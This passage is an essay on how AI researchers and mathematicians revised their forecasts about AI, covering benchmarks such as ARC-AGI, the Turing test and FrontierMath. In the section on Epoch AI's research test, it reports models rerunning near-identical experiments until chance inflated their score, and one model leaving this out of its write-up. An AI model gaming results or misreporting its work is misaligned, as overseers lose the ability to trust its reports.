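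Hinton changed his mind after comparing language models with the human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he thought the largest models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any person knows. This suggested to him that the method for training neural networks might be better than whatever the brain uses. Thousands of copies of a model can also share what each one learns, which people can't do. He had spent much of his career assuming that making networks more like the brain would make them better, so he was revising his theory as well as his timeline. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

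The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-4 was trained on thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and its knowledge may only reflect that. The argument about copies doesn't have this problem, but it was just as true in 2015. Changing one's mind because of an old argument isn't necessarily a mistake, since this one only becomes urgent once the copies have something worth sharing.

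Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier. He has since said that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years but didn't take them seriously enough, partly because he wanted to believe that his work was good for the world. This is an admission of biased assimilation, and it means that his large revision in 2023 was based partly on evidence he should have used earlier. He now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI.

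Hofstadter's two statements are only a year apart. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless about being clueless. He and a colleague had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date. Others soon found that GPT-3 could often recognise such questions as nonsense if the prompt told it that some of them would be. In an interview a year later, Hofstadter said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that this was traumatic. He had long held that a mind depends on loops, in which a system perceives and responds to itself, whereas signals in a language model pass through the network in one direction. (The model does read each word it has written before it chooses the next, so there is a loop of a kind.)

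That July he wrote in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4, then the best model, had produced in his voice was hollow and nothing like his own writing. Within weeks of that article, he also said in an interview that machines might soon leave humanity behind. The two views are consistent, because the interview was mostly about the direction of progress and the article was about one result. But he gave no date or probability, and a reader who saw only one of the two statements would badly misjudge his opinion.

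Hinton has also overestimated the pace of progress. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus pointed out in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that no radiologist had lost their job to it. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

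Tetlock would recognise that defence, and it has some merit here, since software did become very good at many kinds of scan. But Hinton had given a date and practical advice, and following the advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse. In 2016 he was too quick to predict what would happen to a profession from what a program could do, and before 2023 he was too cautious about what programs would be able to do. These two errors suggest that he has no general bias towards early or late dates.

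### Karpathy's two months

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, changed his tone within three months. Wiblin recounts that in October 2025 Karpathy said agents produced "slop" and would take another decade to get right. In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Business Today (2025) reported that he compared the new tools to alien technology with no manual, and thought they could make him ten times as powerful if he learned to use them.

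Early in 2026 he explained that, in his view, Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, The Decoder reports. By then he was giving most of his instructions in English and noticing that his ability to write code by hand was fading. In November he had written about 80% of his code himself and agents had written the rest, but in December agents wrote about 80%. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he added that there were "a number of asterisks", but that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. By March, according to Fortune (2026), he was describing his state of mind as a "psychosis" and was nervous that he was no longer at the forefront.

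Karpathy's statements conflict less than the episode notes for Wiblin's podcast suggest by calling this a complete reversal. In October he described the agents he was using, and he still stands by that description. He also made a forecast about agents that could do the work of an employee, which he thought would need abilities such as learning on the job. He had also said that ten years was an optimistic timeline by most people's standards. Agents that write most of his code don't refute that forecast, though they came much sooner than his listeners in October would have guessed.

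A modest improvement in ability can also cause a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 40 minutes. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the programmer has to do the whole task after each failure, delegating takes 64 minutes on average, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. At 75% it takes 55 minutes, so delegating saves time. Someone who judges by their own working day will experience this as a big change. This would explain how Karpathy could be right about his work while Epoch AI's index showed no jump.

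Karpathy's change of mind is good evidence that agents had become useful to expert programmers, particularly as tens of thousands of others reported the same thing that month. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, and he didn't present it as a new timeline.

### LeCun on what text can teach

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has kept to his position that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

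One of his examples, from an interview in January 2022, was putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within a year, ChatGPT could say that the object would move. Either some text does explain this, or a model can work it out from text about other things, and both possibilities count against his claim about what language contains.

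In 2023 he gave a more general argument. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n words is entirely right is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each word, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can't notice and fix its own mistakes. If the model fixes 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of finishing 10,000 words without a lasting error is about 90%. The assumption doesn't hold for reasoning models, which often go back over their work, or for coding agents, which run tests and try again until the tests pass. LeCun could reply that reinforcement learning was the redesign he had in mind. He hadn't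 said what would count as a redesign, so he could attribute nearly any success to one.

His broader thesis has not been settled. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model, and he argues that most of what people know about the physical world comes from such data. The comparison is disputable because video is far more repetitive than text. But machines remain much worse at physical work than at mathematics, as he would expect. A robot that could wire an unfamiliar house using mainly what it had learned from language would be strong evidence against his thesis.

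His disagreement with the rest of the field is also mostly about method. In late 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. He pointed out that this was close to what OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying, so a survey limited to dates would have shown the two men in agreement.

### Marcus's wall and his bet

Marcus's best-known prediction is the title of his March 2022 Nautilus article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." He argued that larger models were getting better at predicting words, which isn't the same as understanding them, and that progress might already be reaching diminishing returns. Research from DeepMind and elsewhere had found that models bigger than GPT-3 improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In a recent contest at NetHack, a dungeon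 game whose map changes every time, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by a score of three to one.

Three months later Minerva raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%, and GPT-4 followed within a year. The article was wrong as a forecast of near-term progress in reasoning. Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise all the same concerns again, and that a wall needn't mean the end of progress in every direction. He later told Communications of the ACM that the original article was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That was one of its claims, and it remains undecided. But the article also said that the limits might be close, which this description leaves out.

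Reasoning models make the remaining dispute harder to settle. In his review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes their training as a major new stage in which models developed strategies that look like reasoning. Marcus can fairly argue that more text alone had not been enough, and his opponents that nobody had to program these strategies in.

In 2025 Marcus went further and argued that models such as o3 had vindicated hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems, because they run ordinary computer code. The proofs of 2026 could support him in the same way, since Lean is a symbolic program. But the models that won olympiad gold wrote their proofs in English, so neural networks can evidently do a good deal of rigorous reasoning without a formal language. Marcus was right if a hybrid is any neural network that uses a calculator or a compiler, though few people would ever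 have disagreed with that. The leading models aren't hybrids in the stricter sense of having symbolic rules built into their thinking.

On 30 December 2024 he made a much clearer commitment. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by then. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, says it will. The tasks, in brief, are:

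- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- master almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book
- write an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery
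- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Both have promised to give the money away whatever happens, so they are betting on who picks the charity. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people together gave Brundage a 17% chance.

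That forecast predates the mathematical results of 2026. Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so the translation task now looks nearly complete, though the rules suggest a test of 20 papers with no failures. Even if AI also manages the first six tasks, that makes only seven, and Brundage would still need the book, the screenplay or the discovery. The discovery may be the most promising if the judges accept a theorem, since agents found the proof on the Navier–Stokes equations with little human involvement. Brundage could also lose on the "bug-free" requirement, because Greenblatt found that agents' largest projects contained poor code.

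The bet is more clearly defined than the earlier exchange with Alexander. The two men expect different results, they have a deadline and a panel of judges, and both agreed beforehand that completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A task counts if it could be done with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. The outcome may not show whether Marcus is right about scaling, because he could win despite being wrong or lose to a system he would call a hybrid.

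Marcus's emphasis has shifted towards money and regulation. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, Marcus (2026) recalled his August 2023 warning that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He argued that the companies had no lasting advantage over one another, that prices had fallen and profits remained elusive, and that reliability might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested.

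Part of that warning has proved wrong. The technology's two leading companies were together earning more than $50 billion a year by mid-2026, so it isn't a dud in the sense of having no customers. Wiblin also reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it wasn't selling them at a loss. That margin excludes training costs, however, and Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. The industry was spending about $600 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026 and would need revenue of a similar size each year to earn it back. It is unclear whether it will, and neither outcome would show whether language models understand anything.

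In September Gary Marcus told PBS News that companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). His view that AI is overrated is consistent with his view that it is dangerous, because an unreliable system can do a great deal of harm when people trust it too much.

### Fast progress and slow effects

The capability jumps contradict very little of what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have said, though the two are often grouped with Marcus and LeCun as sceptics. When OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score in March 2023, they replied that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI's abilities may grow quickly but argue that its economic and social effects will still take decades.

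"AI as Normal Technology" divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factory owners, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Safety rules slow the process further where mistakes have serious consequences. Electricity was also a normal technology in this sense, so the word "normal" is not meant to belittle AI.

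Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in the way Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. So did the experts' forecasts in METR's first trial, in which good scores on artificial tasks didn't carry over to mature software projects. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider the rapid spread of ChatGPT a counterexample, because they think the number of users is the wrong measure. They cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

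Programming is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption, because Karpathy and many others reorganised their work within about a month, without waiting for new buildings or regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that software is the easiest field to change, because mistakes are easy to detect and its users understand the tools best. If so, hospitals, courts and schools should take much longer, and it would be strong evidence against the theory if any of them changed as fast as programming did.

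Revenue is another test of how fast AI will transform the economy. In May 2026 the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic were running at less than 0.1% of the world economy, which fits a slow transformation as well as the start of a fast one. But Anthropic's sales had been growing so quickly that, by Wiblin's calculation, they would equal the world's present output in early 2028 if the rate continued. Growth has to slow before then. If it slows while AI is still used mainly for writing software, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor, but if it slows only after other industries have reorganised around AI, they will have been wrong to expect the transformation to take decades.

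## Moved goalposts and corrected tests

When Marcus said that his article about a wall had been about AGI all along, his opponents could reply that he was moving the goalposts. People often make this accusation in arguments about AI, and they mean several things by it. Strictly, someone moves the goalposts if they name a test in advance, say that passing it would settle some claim, and then, once a machine has passed, replace the test but keep the claim.

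Many people who seem to have moved the goalposts haven't. A test may turn out to measure something other than what its designers intended, in which case they should replace it. Or the people who dismiss a test after a machine passes it may never have accepted it, while those who did accept it have gone quiet.

Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the strict version. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a program can reason about unfamiliar problems. She says a program with this ability would pass a certain test 80% of the time, and one without it only 5% of the time. If the program passes, her 10% should become 64%. She can stay at 10% only by deciding that a program without the ability was just as likely to pass, which contradicts what she said before. But suppose she learns that the answers had been online for years. She might reasonably raise the 5% to 60%, which would leave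 her at about 13%. The leak justifies the change because anyone can confirm it without knowing whether the program passed.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, worked on a similar problem around 1970. He argued that scientists needn't give up a theory at the first contrary result, and that they usually keep its core and change a surrounding assumption. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory. They kept the theory, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the deviation, and found Neptune. Lakatos called such a change progressive because it makes a new prediction that comes true. He called a series of changes degenerating if each one only explains away the latest failure. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, so a revision can look scientific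 when someone makes it and still fail.

By Lakatos's standard, a critic who replaces a test should be able to name another task the machine will fail at, preferably before anyone has tried it.

### Chess and conversation

AI researchers have complained for decades that a problem stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a program solves it. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a year later won a match. Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

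He dropped a criterion after a machine had met it, but this was a corrected test because he had a good reason that didn't depend on disliking the result. He had expected mastery of chess to come with other abilities, and Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, had none. His mistake should still have made him less sure of his other guesses about which tasks require thought.

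The Turing test is a harder case. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 such games with students and paid online participants. In each game, the interrogator talked to the person and the machine at the same time for up to five minutes.

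| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without one | 21% |

The persona was a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture and mostly wrote messages of fewer than five words. When GPT-4.5 used it, interrogators chose the model over the real person nearly three times out of four. Turing had predicted only that by about 2000 an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. The two newer models met that standard even without a persona, and ELIZA came within seven points of it, which suggests the standard was low.

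Someone who had called the Turing test decisive and then abandoned it in 2025 would have moved the goalposts. But the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued by 1981 that a machine could pass without understanding anything, so they and their followers have not moved the goalposts. Neither have people who insist on a longer conversation because the rules of Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's 2002 bet call for two-hour interviews.

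Jones and Bergen also found evidence of a flaw in the Turing test itself. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Most made small talk, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. A machine now has to hide its knowledge to pass, so the test measures how human the machine seems, which was easier to equate with intelligence in 1950.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's original 1950 instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. They call claims that models have passed the test premature. Returning to the original rules isn't moving the goalposts, but Jones and Bergen point out that this experiment used an older model, so the stricter rules may not explain the different result.

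Someone who thinks that GPT-4.5 passed only because it was trained on so much American slang can at least predict that models will do worse in a language with less training text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested this in Finnish, and the model passed. It also describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about bodily experience. A critic could turn that failure into a progressive revision by predicting, say, that models will also fail to pass as dancers or nurses.

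### Chollet's three sets of puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-documented case, because François Chollet and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, have published their reasons for each version. In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He also suggested that a program that solved the puzzles as well as people do could learn, from demonstrations alone, a wide range of work that normally requires human-like intelligence. This is a strong claim, but it falls short of saying that such a program would be AGI.

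On the day in December 2024 when OpenAI announced o3's scores, Willison (2024) quoted a clear admission of surprise from Chollet: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet added that passing the test didn't amount to AGI, that ARC Prize had been saying so all year, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. Because this reminder came out with the score, it is weak evidence of what ARC Prize had said before. But the 2019 paper had no rule that passing meant AGI, so Chollet didn't move the goalposts in the strict sense. However, o3's failures on easy puzzles did count against his suggestion that solving ARC-AGI would bring broad abilities.

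He also made a testable forecast that o3 would score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, and that a smart person would score over 95%. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and o3 scored 3% on it, as *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reported a month later. The average person scored 60%, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people. The high-powered versions of o3 mostly timed out, so nobody properly tested the forecast for o3 with a lot of computing power.

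Chollet's correct prediction of failure is less impressive than it looks, because ARC Prize had designed the test, ARC-AGI-2, to be hard for systems like o3. Its puzzles were also harder for people. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the original set.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, changed the format to unfamiliar games, which come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that Chollet was already preparing ARC-AGI-3 when the best models were scoring 1% or 2% on ARC-AGI-2. This timing counts against the idea that ARC Prize brings out a new test whenever a machine passes the old one.

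ARC Prize lists scores on all three versions. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 with Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from Thinking Machines, both from November 2026.

| | Released | GPT-6.2 | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 95.8% | 81.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% | 2.6% |

Inkling's scores suggest that ARC-AGI-3 measures something the earlier puzzles missed. Inkling solved four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2, so it should have scored more than 3% on ARC-AGI-3 if the new test were only a harder version of the old one. In Lakatos's terms, this revision was progressive because it revealed a real difference between models that had looked similar.

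Lukas Donkers, a developer of ARC-AGI-3, said in advance that a perfect score on the test wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be confident it hadn't as long as the test remained unsolved (Push to Talk, *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*). He therefore can't fairly be accused of moving the goalposts if a system passes and he says it isn't AGI, but he can't ignore the pass either. Before the result is known, the revisions he expects to make have to average zero, so if a failure lowers the probability that AGI has arrived, a pass has to raise it.

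The original puzzles lasted five years, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months before GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Anyone who uses that rule should take the tests' shrinking lifetimes as evidence that AGI is closer than they thought in 2024.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The efficiency part of this standard could still shift, because efficiency can be measured in moves, money or training data. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but the run cost about $19,000. Someone who hasn't chosen a measure beforehand can always pick one on which the machine still does worse than people.

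### Definitions of AGI

Definitions can shift, just as tests can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, counts an AI as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It measures ten broad abilities, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

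Because the scale was published before any model had reached 100%, everyone will be able to see the change if its authors add an eleventh ability once a model gets there. But a total can hide a serious gap. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, and a model could in principle score 90% without being able to remember what it did yesterday.

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They reasoned that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or skill at everything, since no human has either. They could accept all of Hendrycks's measurements and still disagree with him about whether AGI exists. Neither group has moved the goalposts, because the two never agreed on what counts as AGI.

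*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without using the definition that psychologists already have. In psychology, the general factor, or g, reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This is why an employer can infer something about a person's other abilities from a bar exam result. The same inference is risky for a model that can get full marks in one area and zero in another. Many tests that people later dismissed as inadequate were good tests of humans.

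### What high scores leave out

Some new tests have a better justification than the failure of an old one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question.

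A drop of this size can occur without any hidden weakness. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The drop still matters, because someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs every answer in the run to be right.

The scores also don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and only if the failure would seem absurd. The more informative finding is that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports this with a different set of questions. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items on each of three attempts, and counting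 objects was the weakest skill.

These results are evidence that AI is unreliable, especially with images, but they don't show that it can't do original mathematics. Someone who had claimed it can't, and who responded to the Navier–Stokes proof by citing miscounted mugs, would be moving the goalposts, even though counting mugs is a fair test of reliability.

Epoch AI tested whether AI can do the work of an AI researcher, which is still an open question. It gave two models 3,000 hours each on a graphics processor and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

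GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower speed. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although they acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the result. Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but still fell short of the human method.

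This is some of the best evidence that high scores on coding and mathematics overstate a model's ability to do research, because the models had to choose an idea, test it and judge honestly whether it worked. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related point that most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. But Epoch AI ran only one task and compared the models with a published success. Most new training methods people try don't work either, so a typical human researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match that result.

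The result will probably be out of date soon. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. Six weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test, which is a good way to avoid arguments about goalposts. If a later model matches a human method it has never seen, people who cited the 15% will have to say what they now believe.

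### Missed dates and looser definitions

Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. They forecast an achievement by some date, and when the date passes, they count something smaller as the achievement. This is harder to notice than a sceptic's new test because it looks like a forecast that came true.

Hinton came close to moving the goalposts when he said that his forecast about radiologists had meant only the reading of images. But his advice to stop training radiologists had made sense only if software was about to replace them.

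Vague forecasts make it easier to move the goalposts. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He was right by December if he meant programs that could write software for hours without supervision, but too early if he meant programs that could do an employee's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

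A forecaster can also lower a requirement openly, as Kokotajlo did when he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need. He kept the same milestone, gave his reason and published both the old and new horizons, so readers can work out how much of the change in his forecast date came from the lower requirement.

Companies have an obvious motive to dispute tests on which they did badly. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol got a low score on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the score to the software through which the model played. ARC Prize's standard version let a model keep only the notes it chose to write. OpenAI's version preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions to fit its context window. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got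 past the first.

OpenAI had a stake in the complaint, but anyone could check it by running the same model both ways. ARC Prize did so in September with Astra, which scored 63% with the standard software and 99.9% with a version that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize published both scores. The lower one is a better guide to what the model can do from its own notes, and the higher one to what customers can get from it.

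### Questions to ask about a revised standard

Whether the person revising a standard is a sceptic or an optimist, a reader can ask the same questions:

- Did this person state the old standard before the result came in, and what did they say that meeting it would show?
- Could someone find the fault in the old test without knowing who had passed it, and would this person have complained if the result had gone the other way?
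- When did they start work on the new test? ARC-AGI-3 was in preparation while models were still failing ARC-AGI-2, which is more reassuring than a test that someone thought of a week after a record score.
- Would ordinary people meet the new standard? If they wouldn't, a machine's failure doesn't show that it is below human level.
- What do they now expect to happen that they didn't expect before, and what result would prove them wrong?
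- How far did their probability move? A person can have excellent reasons for replacing a test and still owe an update, because even a flawed test is rarely worthless.

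## How mathematicians reacted to AI proofs

Mathematics is probably the best field for judging whether experts revised their beliefs well, because computers can check proofs, several leading mathematicians had publicly stated their expectations, and the surprises of 2026 came only weeks apart. That pace also makes the record harder to interpret, because people had little time to revise their forecasts between results. Some experts who look stubborn had simply not updated their forecasts yet.

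### Problems that seemed safe for years

After Google DeepMind's programs reached silver-medal level at the 2024 olympiad, Epoch AI asked three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal about automated research. Timothy Gowers said the programs were well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years. Terence Tao didn't expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, because he thought people would first need long experience working alongside it.

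In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models solved 2% of them. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports Tao's view that, in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student with an AI and a lot of algebra software. According to Wolf (2025), Tao also predicted that the hardest of the original problems would "resist AIs for several years".

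In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) recalls a general feeling at the launch that the benchmark was safe for years and that models wouldn't score above 5%. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. In May 2025, Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians, including He, to Berkeley to write a harder set called Tier 4. Models from that spring scored almost nothing on Tier 4. The best score had risen to about 10% by October, and Claude Fable reached 90% by the summer of 2026.

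Tao's "several years" therefore turned out to be less than two, a smaller error than the jump in scores suggests. He was also half right about method: the models used algebra software, as he had expected, but didn't need a graduate student's help. They improved partly because they now use other programs, such as the algebra package Sage, for calculations. Three years earlier, a model asked for the seventh digit of 23/145 would in effect have guessed.

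Yang-Hui He concludes that AI can now solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. This claim goes too far, because every problem in Epoch AI's Tier 4 set has a single number as its answer and was written by someone who knew how to solve it. Epoch AI also keeps a set of problems that nobody had solved, which mathematicians rated for importance in advance. His own figures for that set, from autumn 2026, are much lower.

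| Rating | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

AI alone solved five of these ten, and people working with AI solved the other five. Even so, this was fast progress. When Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page introduced the first 14 problems early in 2026, the best models showed little promise on them, and sometimes gave up after recognising that a problem was open. Epoch AI also listed in advance the ways a solution might mean less than it seemed. For example, a person might have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper might already contain most of the answer, or a company might have run a huge search on a supercomputer. Critics who raise these objections now are therefore applying standards set before the problems were solved.

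In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy observed that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He recalls that mathematicians took this as a joke because the trend had only two data points. The forecast now looks cautious, even though its date was four years earlier than the one Borcherds gave in 2024. But people remember the crude extrapolations that worked and forget the rest, so this one success is weak evidence for the method.

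### A bet conceded early

In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt posted on social media making fun of predictions about AI. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, offered him a bet, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* gives the terms. Besiroglu would win if, by 2030, AI could produce number theory papers on its own that Litt judged to be as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt $750. At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he was at least 75% sure that AI would fail.

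By August 2026 Litt had conceded the bet, which cost him $750, although it had more than three years left to run and no AI had yet met its terms. He expected one to do so very soon. Under the martingale property, people should update their beliefs on such an expectation immediately, but few do so when it costs them money and they still have years left.

Litt also explained why he had been wrong. In 2025 the models already had more mathematical knowledge than any person. A person with that much knowledge would have been doing very good research, and the models weren't, so he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. They acquired some of these more easily than he expected. Others turned out to be unnecessary because the models were so far ahead of people in other areas.

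He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covers a small part of what mathematicians do. Hofstadter had made a similar mistake about chess.

Litt's next forecast shows that he had changed his theory as well as his timeline, and had learned to give less weight to what he could imagine. In September, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that it was hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but that he expected it to.

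A long list of problems solved by AI at several laboratories contains less independent evidence than its length suggests, because the models seem to solve the same problems. Litt's *The End of Mathematics* (2026) describes three groups that found very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, at least two of them with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reproduced many of each other's results.

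### What Tao and Buzzard said in 2025

In the second half of 2025, Tao told Live Science for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that he thought AI would go through the literature within a few years and settle thousands of conjectures, including a few famous ones. Yet he also said that in 20 or 30 years an AI might be able to produce a typical paper of today automatically.

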